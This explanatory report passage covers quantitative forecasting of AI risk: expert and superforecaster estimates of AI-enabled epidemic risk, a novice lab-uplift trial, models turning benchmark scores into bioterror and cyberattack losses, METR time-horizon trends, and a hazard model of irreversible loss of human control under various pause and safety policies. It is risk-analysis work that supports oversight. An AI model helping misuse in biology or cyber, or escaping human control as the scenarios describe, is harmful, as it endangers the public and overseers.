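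*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output. The link between scores and risk is still weak, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists it among the field's unsolved problems, partly because realistic tests with enough qualified participants are slow and expensive.

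### An epidemic forecast for 2028

The largest survey of this kind is *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments, for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert answered 0.3 percent.

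The institute then asked how the answer would change in 13 scenarios about AI capabilities. In one of them, an AI system matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in laboratory experiments. The median expert put the risk for 2028 at 1.5 percent if this happened in the first quarter of 2026. The generalists gave similar answers.

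In a hazard model, a score that is 0 below this threshold and 1 above it would raise the hazard fivefold if its coefficient b were about 1.6. Here the experts supply both the ratio and the level of risk from their own judgement.

Most participants thought that AI would not pass the virology threshold until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped develop the test, tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had already passed the threshold by April 2025. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, o3 scored 43.8 percent on the whole test, while virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions chosen to match their own expertise. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, found that the top score on the test's text-only questions more than quadrupled between November 2022 and April 2025.

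This error in timing could make an unconditional forecast five times too low, even if the conditional estimate was exactly right. Someone who gave AI almost no chance of passing the threshold by early 2026 would forecast a risk of about 0.3 percent for 2028. Once AI had passed it, the experts' conditional estimate implied a risk of 1.5 percent.

### Combining the two probabilities

An unconditional forecast needs the probability q that AI passes the threshold in time. If r1 is the risk when it does and r0 the risk when it does not, the forecast is

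q × r1 + (1 − q) × r0

If the probability q that AI passes the threshold before the year begins is 40 percent, the annual risk is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.78 percent. Each additional 10 percentage points of q adds 0.12 percentage points to the risk. Estimating q requires a separate forecast of AI progress. For example, *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* estimates when AI might cross such thresholds as groundwork for a later forecast of annual risk.

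This calculation leaves out several things. Each row after the first in the table changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Risk for the year |
|---|---|
| 40% chance of passing the threshold before the year begins | 0.78% |
| A further 30% chance of passing it during the year | 0.96% |
| An even chance of strong safeguards if AI passes it | 0.56% |
| A conditional risk equally likely to be 0.5% or 4.5% | 1.18% |

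The second row assumes that AI is equally likely to pass the threshold at any point in the year and that the risk rises immediately when it does. On average, the higher risk applies for half the year. But an attacker would need time to use the new capability, so the true figure would probably be between 0.78 and 0.96 percent.

The third row uses the institute's estimates for safeguards. In a scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 percent. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The table uses 0.4 percent as a rough substitute for the virology threshold.

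In the last row, 0.5 and 4.5 percent are each a factor of three away from 1.5 percent. Their average is 2.5 percent, because 4.5 is 3 points above 1.5 while 0.5 is only 1 point below it. Similarly, the median estimate can be well below the average when some experts consider the risk much higher than the rest do.

The experts' 0.3 percent forecast was unconditional, so it already included whatever chance they gave AI of passing the threshold. A forecaster who gave AI a 5 percent chance of passing, and put the risk at 0.3 percent overall and 1.5 percent if AI passed, would have to put it at about 0.24 percent if AI didn't pass. Using 0.3 percent as r0 is reasonable only because most participants thought an early pass was unlikely.

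The date in the condition also matters. A result in early 2026 leaves more than a year and a half before 2028 for AI to improve further and more people to gain access to it. The 1.5 percent estimate includes the experts' guesses about that period, much as a landmark model's baseline includes the usual growth in scores. If AI passed the threshold in December 2027 instead, the risk for 2028 might be quite different.

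### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

A high score on a written test does not show that AI can help a novice in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether AI gives novices such help. The trial, run by the nonprofit Active Site, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt a series of laboratory tasks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025, some without their usual biosecurity safeguards.

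Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the predictions with the share of novices who completed all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
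| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to about five people succeeding in one group and four in the other. With so few successes, the true success rate with AI could have been as high as about 13 percent. The result is therefore inconsistent with the median forecast of 27 percent but compatible with a modest benefit.

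A conditional risk estimate depends heavily on the choice of test. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI could enable people with limited training to match or exceed experts on biology tasks done on a computer. An estimate conditional on such a result would mislead readers who took the result to mean that these people would do equally well in a laboratory.

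Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, although o3 had already passed the virology threshold that raised the earlier group's estimate to 1.5 percent. Passing a threshold therefore does not automatically move forecasts to the level that an earlier group said it would. The difference does not prove that the earlier estimate was wrong, because the two surveys had different samples and some of the later forecasters may not have known about o3's result.

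After seeing the trial results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and 9 raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

Unusually, the survey includes forecasts of both the score and the risk at different scores. Forecasters imagined a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of the AI group succeeded, 0.7 percent if 25 percent did and 1.3 percent if half did. They expected a success rate of about 7 percent, and interpolating between the first two estimates gives a risk of roughly 0.34 percent. The three risk estimates lie almost on a straight line, so uncertainty about the success rate would barely change the average risk. Uncertainty about the score is important in Cox's model because of the exponential.

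Laboratory trials take months, and developers release new models more often than that. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes predicting trial results from benchmark scores. It defines uplift as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it, which was about 0.8 in the Active Site trial. A regression fitted to past trials would estimate a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and researchers would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the estimate was worrying. The regression would need results from many trials, and the relationship between benchmark scores and uplift could change as models improve.

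### From a trial result to an annual risk

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, breaks the conversion from capability score to risk into smaller estimates. The report covers only epidemics that individuals or very small groups cause deliberately. It estimates the risk if a randomised trial found that AI raises the share of science graduates able to synthesise an influenza virus by 10 percentage points, for example from 1 to 11 percent, and a panel of judges also rated AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory.

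The model uses six quantities: the number of people in a group, the share with the laboratory skills, the share who could overcome the operational obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. Multiplying the first four gives the expected number of attempts a year by capable people. The table below shows this calculation with Righetti's central estimates.

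| Group | Attempts a year, baseline | Attempts a year, thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 0.0060 | 0.0121 |
| Science graduates | 0.0016 | 0.0343 |
| Other people | 0.0005 | 0.0104 |
| Total | 0.0081 | 0.0568 |

Righetti estimates that an attempt has about a 20 percent chance of causing an epidemic, so the totals imply annual risks of about 0.16 and 1.1 percent. Righetti's own simulations, which allow for uncertainty in every quantity, give 0.15 percent (90 percent interval 0.02 to 1.4 percent) and 1.05 percent (0.15 to 13 percent). Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year to about 14,000.

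Only part of this increase comes directly from the trial result. Changing only the graduates' laboratory success rate, from 1 to 11 percent, raises the annual risk to about 0.47 percent. The rest comes from Righetti's judgement that AI would also help the other groups, and that more people would try if they thought they could succeed. A trial could measure the help to other groups, but the effect on motivation would be hard to measure.

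Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.1 percent at baseline and 0.6 percent with the thresholds passed. These estimates somewhat support Righetti's figures, but the reviewers had first read a draft, which Righetti acknowledges may have anchored them. Their sixfold increase is close to Righetti's sevenfold one, but the uncertainty about the level of risk spans almost two orders of magnitude.

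The report does not forecast when AI will pass its thresholds. The Active Site trial used different tasks and a shorter period, but its results suggest that AI models in mid-2025 had not yet reached the laboratory threshold.

### From benchmark scores to cyber losses

In December 2025 Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied a similar method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one, they estimate

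expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does. Its probability of success is therefore the product of the probabilities of success at each step, given an AI benchmark score and that the earlier steps succeeded. Small improvements at each step can compound quickly. If an attack has five steps and AI raises the chance of success at each from 50 to 60 percent, the attack's chance of success rises from 3.1 to 7.8 percent.

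The scores come from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking competition tasks, and BountyBench, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities. For a given benchmark task, estimators assume that attackers have unrestricted access to an AI system that can solve that task and all easier ones, and then estimate each quantity in the model. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), did this for a single step, creating malware.

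Murray and colleagues compare the expected loss for a baseline without useful AI, AI with the best scores as of October 2025, and a future AI system that can solve every task. In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the October 2025 level raises the expected loss above the baseline. An AI system that solves every task raises it further.

The size of these increases is very uncertain. Nine human experts made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to answer as five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, the AI's probability estimates were close to the human experts', but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. The resulting increases in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

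The two scenarios in which AI appears to reduce the risk should also be interpreted cautiously. The AI estimators thought that current tools might mislead or slow skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline estimates, which removed some very high values and lowered the average.

Murray and colleagues say that their results are not a forecast and recommend using them for relative comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first. They assume that AI safeguards do not stop attackers and that defences do not improve. They also fix the benchmark score at each of the three levels, although the method allows a probability distribution over scores. Turning the conditional estimates into a forecast would require such a distribution for next year's score and estimates of how defences and safeguards will change.

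An expected loss is also different from the probability of a large loss. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), gives an example of a possible claim that, if a model scores above X, we can be 90 percent confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. The 90 percent describes confidence in the estimate of average damage, not the chance that damage will exceed $1 billion in a particular year.

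The more recent *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates expected harm from both a model's capability and how it is released, so the same benchmark score can imply different risks for a restricted model and a freely downloadable one. It also uses public incident data to set the level of risk in its cyber model.

### Decisions that can use conditional estimates

A developer deciding whether to release a finished model can run the evaluation instead of forecasting the score. In the formula above, q is then either 0 or 1, so only the conditional estimate matters. The developer can also commit to a response before it has a commercial reason to play down a worrying result.

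Many AI companies have policies that require certain safeguards once a model reaches a given capability. Murray and colleagues object that such policies do not measure risk, so nobody can tell whether the safeguards are sufficient. Conditional risk estimates with and without safeguards address this problem. In the influenza scenario, the safeguards reduce the annual risk of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people from 1.25 to 0.4 percent. This would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year, which a government could compare with the cost of the safeguards.

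If both probabilities were one-tenth as high, the safeguards would still cut the risk by about two-thirds but prevent only 85 expected deaths. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advises against basing decisions on its exact figures yet. Righetti is more willing to draw conclusions from uncertain numbers and argues that an AI system that passed the report's thresholds would justify targeted safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) likewise presents numerical risk models as a way to make decisions under uncertainty. Even a rough model shows which assumptions the decision depends on and where experts disagree.

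Timing matters again for measures that have to begin before AI passes a threshold. Suppose a DNA screening law takes two years to pass and take effect. A government that waits for the evaluation result would be unprotected for those two years. If it starts now and there is a 40 percent chance that AI reaches the influenza scenario by the time the law takes effect, the full set of safeguards would prevent at least 340 expected deaths in the first year. With a 5 percent chance, the figure would be about 43, and the government might reasonably decide to wait.

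## How the pace of AI progress changes near-term risk

Conditional risk estimates do not specify how fast AI capability will rise. Two research groups have measured how fast it has risen so far, but neither measured danger. A forecaster who uses their trends still has to assume how much each gain in capability adds to the danger.

### Time horizons

METR (2026) rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its set of about 230 tasks, mostly in software, assigns each task the time a skilled person would need. Each AI model typically attempts each task eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

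probability of success = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^β]

Here t is the length of the task, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50 percent, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon.

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the best models' time horizons against their release dates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, but 131 days from 2023 onwards (95 percent interval 107 to 161) and 89 days from 2024 onwards. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. By then, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

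The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their level. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January 2026 set that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation tested, although one possible bias, from stronger human testers working on the harder tasks, could not be checked.

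Overstating every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect a hazard model's forecast unless the baseline hazard comes from a source that measured horizons differently. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, for example, every score is too high by 1.2 doublings, but the gain expected over the next six months is the same.

Extrapolating the trend is risky because the forecast depends on which curve is chosen. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's data and finds that they fit about equally well. Under steady exponential growth, AI reaches a one-month time horizon around September 2028. Under a simple form of accelerating growth, it does so around November 2027. The choice of curve matters less for forecasts a few months ahead, because the curves have less time to diverge.

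Individual measurements can also mislead forecasters. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra considered this much too low because Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to the original prediction but comes from different tasks.

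The trend may also measure the wrong ability for a given hazard. According to METR (2026), horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data on AI's work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times too long at 80 percent success. A constant gap would not affect a forecast of growth, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations did from June to October.

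### A scale built from many benchmarks

A benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / [1 + exp(−a × (C − D))]

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates models. No model has taken every test, but enough have taken several for the researchers to estimate all three quantities from 1,324 scores of 179 models. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

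The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To make this rate easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts capability into a METR time horizon. They say that at 0.55 units a year the time horizon doubles roughly every 5 months, but their formula gives 4.1 months. A doubling time of 5 months corresponds to 0.45 units a year, the slow end of their interval.

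A single score can't show that a model is strong at coding and weak at vision. The trend has also changed at least once. Ho and colleagues estimate that growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024, and an extrapolation made that September would have been slightly too low a year later. In their simulations, the method took two or three months to detect a doubling of the pace and raised false alarms in 38 percent of cases with no change. A three-month forecast could therefore expire before anyone detected a change in the growth rate it assumed.

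The pace may have changed again. METR estimates that benchmark progress at the AI company Anthropic has accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR's broader estimate is also roughly a doubling, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states.

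### What growth adds to the risk

Suppose that each doubling of the time horizon multiplies the hazard of a serious incident by 1.5. This multiplier is invented, and no dataset has measured it. The hazard is for the frontier as a whole, or for a developer whose strongest model keeps pace with it. The table uses the formula for a steadily rising score to show how much a forecaster would understate the cumulative hazard by holding the score at today's value.

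| Window | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| 3 months | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| 6 months | 1.43 | 1.29 |
| 12 months | 2.12 | 1.69 |

With a doubling time of 4.1 months, the last two factors would be 1.37 and 1.92. The understatement stays below 10 percent for about seven weeks at the faster pace in the table and ten weeks at the slower one.

These factors multiply the cumulative hazard, so their effect on the probability depends on the level of risk. At the faster pace, a one-year forecast of 2 percent that assumes a frozen score should rise to 4.2 percent, and a forecast of 50 percent should rise to 77 percent.

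The one-year factor depends more on how much each doubling multiplies the hazard than on which of the two trends is used. At the faster pace, the factor is 1.18 with a multiplier of 1.1 and 10.4 with a multiplier of 3. The multiplier could even be below one if safeguards improve along with capability. Trout and colleagues found that incidents per unit of use fell, but this doesn't show whether the multiplier is below one, because safeguards, users and reporting changed over the same period.

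The multiplier may not be constant either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the hazard depends on the difficulty of the tasks AI can do, a doubling in the first range would raise the hazard less than a doubling in the second. Difficulty rises more steadily with task length beyond 30 minutes, but the data contain few very long tasks.

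The table also assumes smooth growth, but the frontier advances when a developer releases a better model. Suppose a new release doubles the horizon every 3.6 months. A three-month forecast made the day after a release needs no correction, while one made the day before needs a correction factor of almost 1.5. Knowing the release schedule would improve such a forecast more than a better estimate of the trend would.

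A change in the pace of progress has a larger effect over longer windows. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 to 1.8 months, the six-month factor would rise from 1.43 to 2.12, the same as the one-year factor at the old pace.

### Danger from a level and danger from an advance

So far, the hazard has depended only on the current level of capability. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan adds a danger that comes from the advance itself. State hazard is the risk per month of having a model of a given capability in the world. Step hazard is the risk per unit of capability gained, because a developer doesn't yet know the properties of a stronger model. Together they give

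hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace) × exp(−S)

The pace is the capability gained per month, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves both kinds of hazard.

Slowing down affects state and step hazards differently. Suppose that the state hazard is constant at 0.01 a month, a planned advance carries a total step hazard of 0.12, and safety knowledge stays the same. A developer that completes the advance in 12 months has a cumulative hazard of 0.24, or a 21 percent probability of catastrophe. Taking 24 months raises the total to 0.36, or 30 percent, because the state hazard lasts twice as long. But the risk during the first 12 months falls to 16 percent, because only half of the advance happens by then. The slower plan therefore looks safer in a one-year forecast but more dangerous in one that covers the whole advance. It becomes safer overall only if the extra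 time produces enough safety knowledge to offset the added state hazard.

### One total, very different near-term risks

Gan applies the model to a period that starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the full-speed scenario, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent probability of an irreversible loss of human control.

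The hazard rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month. If it stayed at its final value, the probability of catastrophe within a month would be about 70 percent. The probability in the last month of the scenario is lower, about 48 percent, because the hazard reaches 1.20 only at the end.

Gan's formulas also give the risk in each six-month window, assuming no catastrophe has happened before the window starts. The table compares these risks with those from two other calculations that reach the same 75 percent total. In the middle column, each unit of capability carries the same hazard, but capability still accelerates as in Gan's scenario.

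| Window | Constant hazard per month | Constant hazard per unit of capability | Gan's scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0–6 | 37% | 13% | 4% |
| Months 6–12 | 37% | 24% | 11% |
| Months 12–18 | 37% | 62% | 71% |

Someone who knew only the 75 percent total could not tell whether the risk over the next six months was 4 percent or 37 percent. The forecaster also needs to know where on the path we are now. Someone who thought today was equally likely to be month 6 or month 12 would put the six-month risk in Gan's scenario at about 41 percent, the average of two very different figures.

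Holding the hazard fixed underestimates six-month risk, and the error grows as the scenario goes on. At the start, it gives 2.8 percent instead of 4.1 percent. At month 12, when the hazard is about 0.035 a month, it gives 19 percent instead of 71 percent, which could lead people to mistake an emergency for a manageable risk.

### Which numbers are assumptions

Gan takes the 75 percent figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and scales the hazard to match it. The table separates the inputs from the results.

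| Number | Origin |
|---|---|
| 18 months and a 75% risk at full speed | Judgement of the AI Futures Project |
| 40% risk if outside assessors cap each company's risk | Judgement of the AI Futures Project |
| Half of the hazard is state hazard | Gan's assumption |
| Three quarters of the hazard falls in the upper half of the capability range | Gan's assumption |
| Computing power doubles every six months | Gan's assumption |
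| A month of safety research removes 8.3% of later hazard | Fitted to the 40% judgement |
| Three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months | Result |
| The hazard reaches 1.20 a month | Result |

The concentration of risk at the end is only partly built into the model. Even if the hazard per unit of capability is constant, most of the risk falls in the last six months, because growing computing power and AI's contribution to research make capability accelerate. That acceleration results from assumed growth rates, and nobody has mapped Gan's 0-to-1 capability range onto METR's horizons or Ho and colleagues' scale.

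Gan notes that other forecasters consider catastrophe less likely and repeats the analysis with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent. At 25 percent, the risks in the three windows would be about 0.9, 2.4 and 23 percent. Lowering the full-speed risk does not change the shape of the hazard curve, so the last window still has about 29 times the cumulative hazard of the first.

The split between state and step hazard does not affect the full-speed forecast, because Gan fits their sum. It does greatly affect the forecast if developers pause, so a forecaster could be exactly right about the full-speed path and badly wrong about a pause. Suppose capability research stops at month 12 while safety research continues at its usual pace. With the assumed even split, half of the hazard disappears immediately and the six-month risk is about 8 percent. The risk would be 15 percent if all of the hazard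 were state hazard, and zero if all of it were step hazard.

### When scores trigger safeguards

Developers and governments watch the same scores that forecasters use, and may change their plans because of them. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes this threshold as met when capabilities advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic has said that it "may imminently meet" this condition, and Cotra thinks it already has. A forecast that extends the faster trend for another year assumes that whatever Anthropic does in response will not slow progress.

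Gan models a policy that sets a ceiling of 0.0492 a month on the hazard from the industry as a whole. At full speed, the hazard exceeds this ceiling from month 13.1. Under the policy, a developer slows capability research just enough to comply and moves the freed computing power into safety research. The six-month risk from month 12 is then at most 26 percent, compared with 71 percent at full speed. This works only if outside assessors can measure the hazard and safety research is productive enough. If the productivity of safety research is below 0.57 times the fitted value, no policy can keep the hazard under the ceiling without delaying development by more than a year.

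A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. System B has a 9.9 percent risk of an incident over six months if its score keeps rising. If the developer responds to this forecast by immediately adding safeguards that halve the hazard, the risk falls to 5.1 percent. Among 100 such systems, about five would have an incident instead of ten. An evaluator comparing forecasts with outcomes might conclude that the forecasts were twice as high as they should have been, although they were correct for systems without new safeguards. If the evaluator lowered later forecasts to match these outcomes, they would understate the risk for developers that add no safeguards. The evaluator therefore needs to record which safeguards each forecast assumed and which ones the developer used.

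If a developer keeps its highest-scoring models for internal use, the trend in public models' scores flattens, but the internal models keep improving and may still be dangerous. A hazard model based on scores for public models, such as those in Kinniment and colleagues' evaluations, would then miss part of the rise in risk.

Pauses also change the growth that follows them. In Gan's model, computing power quadruples during a 12-month pause. If a developer then puts the same share of its computing power into capability research as before, research runs twice as fast at the same capability as it would have before the pause. A score forecast that only delayed the old path by a year would be too low.

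Rivals may also react. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), when one company cuts its research to the level that would be best for the industry, its competitors slow only part of the way. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes a case where a risk ceiling in the leading country lowers the probability of a catastrophe there but raises it for the world, because a rival country catches up while capability is high. The forecast for one developer could therefore improve while the forecast for the frontier as a whole gets worse.

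### Forecasts under a stated policy

A forecast that depends on a policy should name the policy. Gan's two papers give these probabilities of catastrophe over the whole period:

| Policy | Duration | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 18 months | 75% |
| Every company puts 25% of its computing power into safety research | Not a limit on capability research | 54% |
| A year of safety research first, then full speed | 30 months | 8% |
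| One limit on capability research for all companies | 69 months | 4% |

The 8 percent figure allows for safety research being less productive than the fitted value, and assumes that all spare computing power goes to safety after the first year. The durations differ, so the table can't be used to rank the policies by risk over the next six months. During the first six months of the policy that starts with safety research, capability stays at its initial level and the risk is below 1.4 percent, compared with 4.1 percent at full speed.

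An unconditional forecast averages over what governments and developers might do. Suppose that at month 12 there is a 70 percent chance of continuing at full speed and a 30 percent chance of an immediate pause. The six-month risk is 71 percent at full speed and 8 percent with a pause, so the unconditional forecast is about 52 percent. A government deciding whether to impose the pause should compare 71 percent with 8 percent, because the 52 percent already includes a guess about its own decision.

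The chance of a pause can also change. If it rises when scores rise, developers will be most likely to pause on the paths with the highest scores. Simulating scores from past growth and adding an average chance of a pause afterwards would miss this connection. The simulation has to apply the policy at each step, as Gan's ceiling does, and then calculate the next score from the pace the policy allows.
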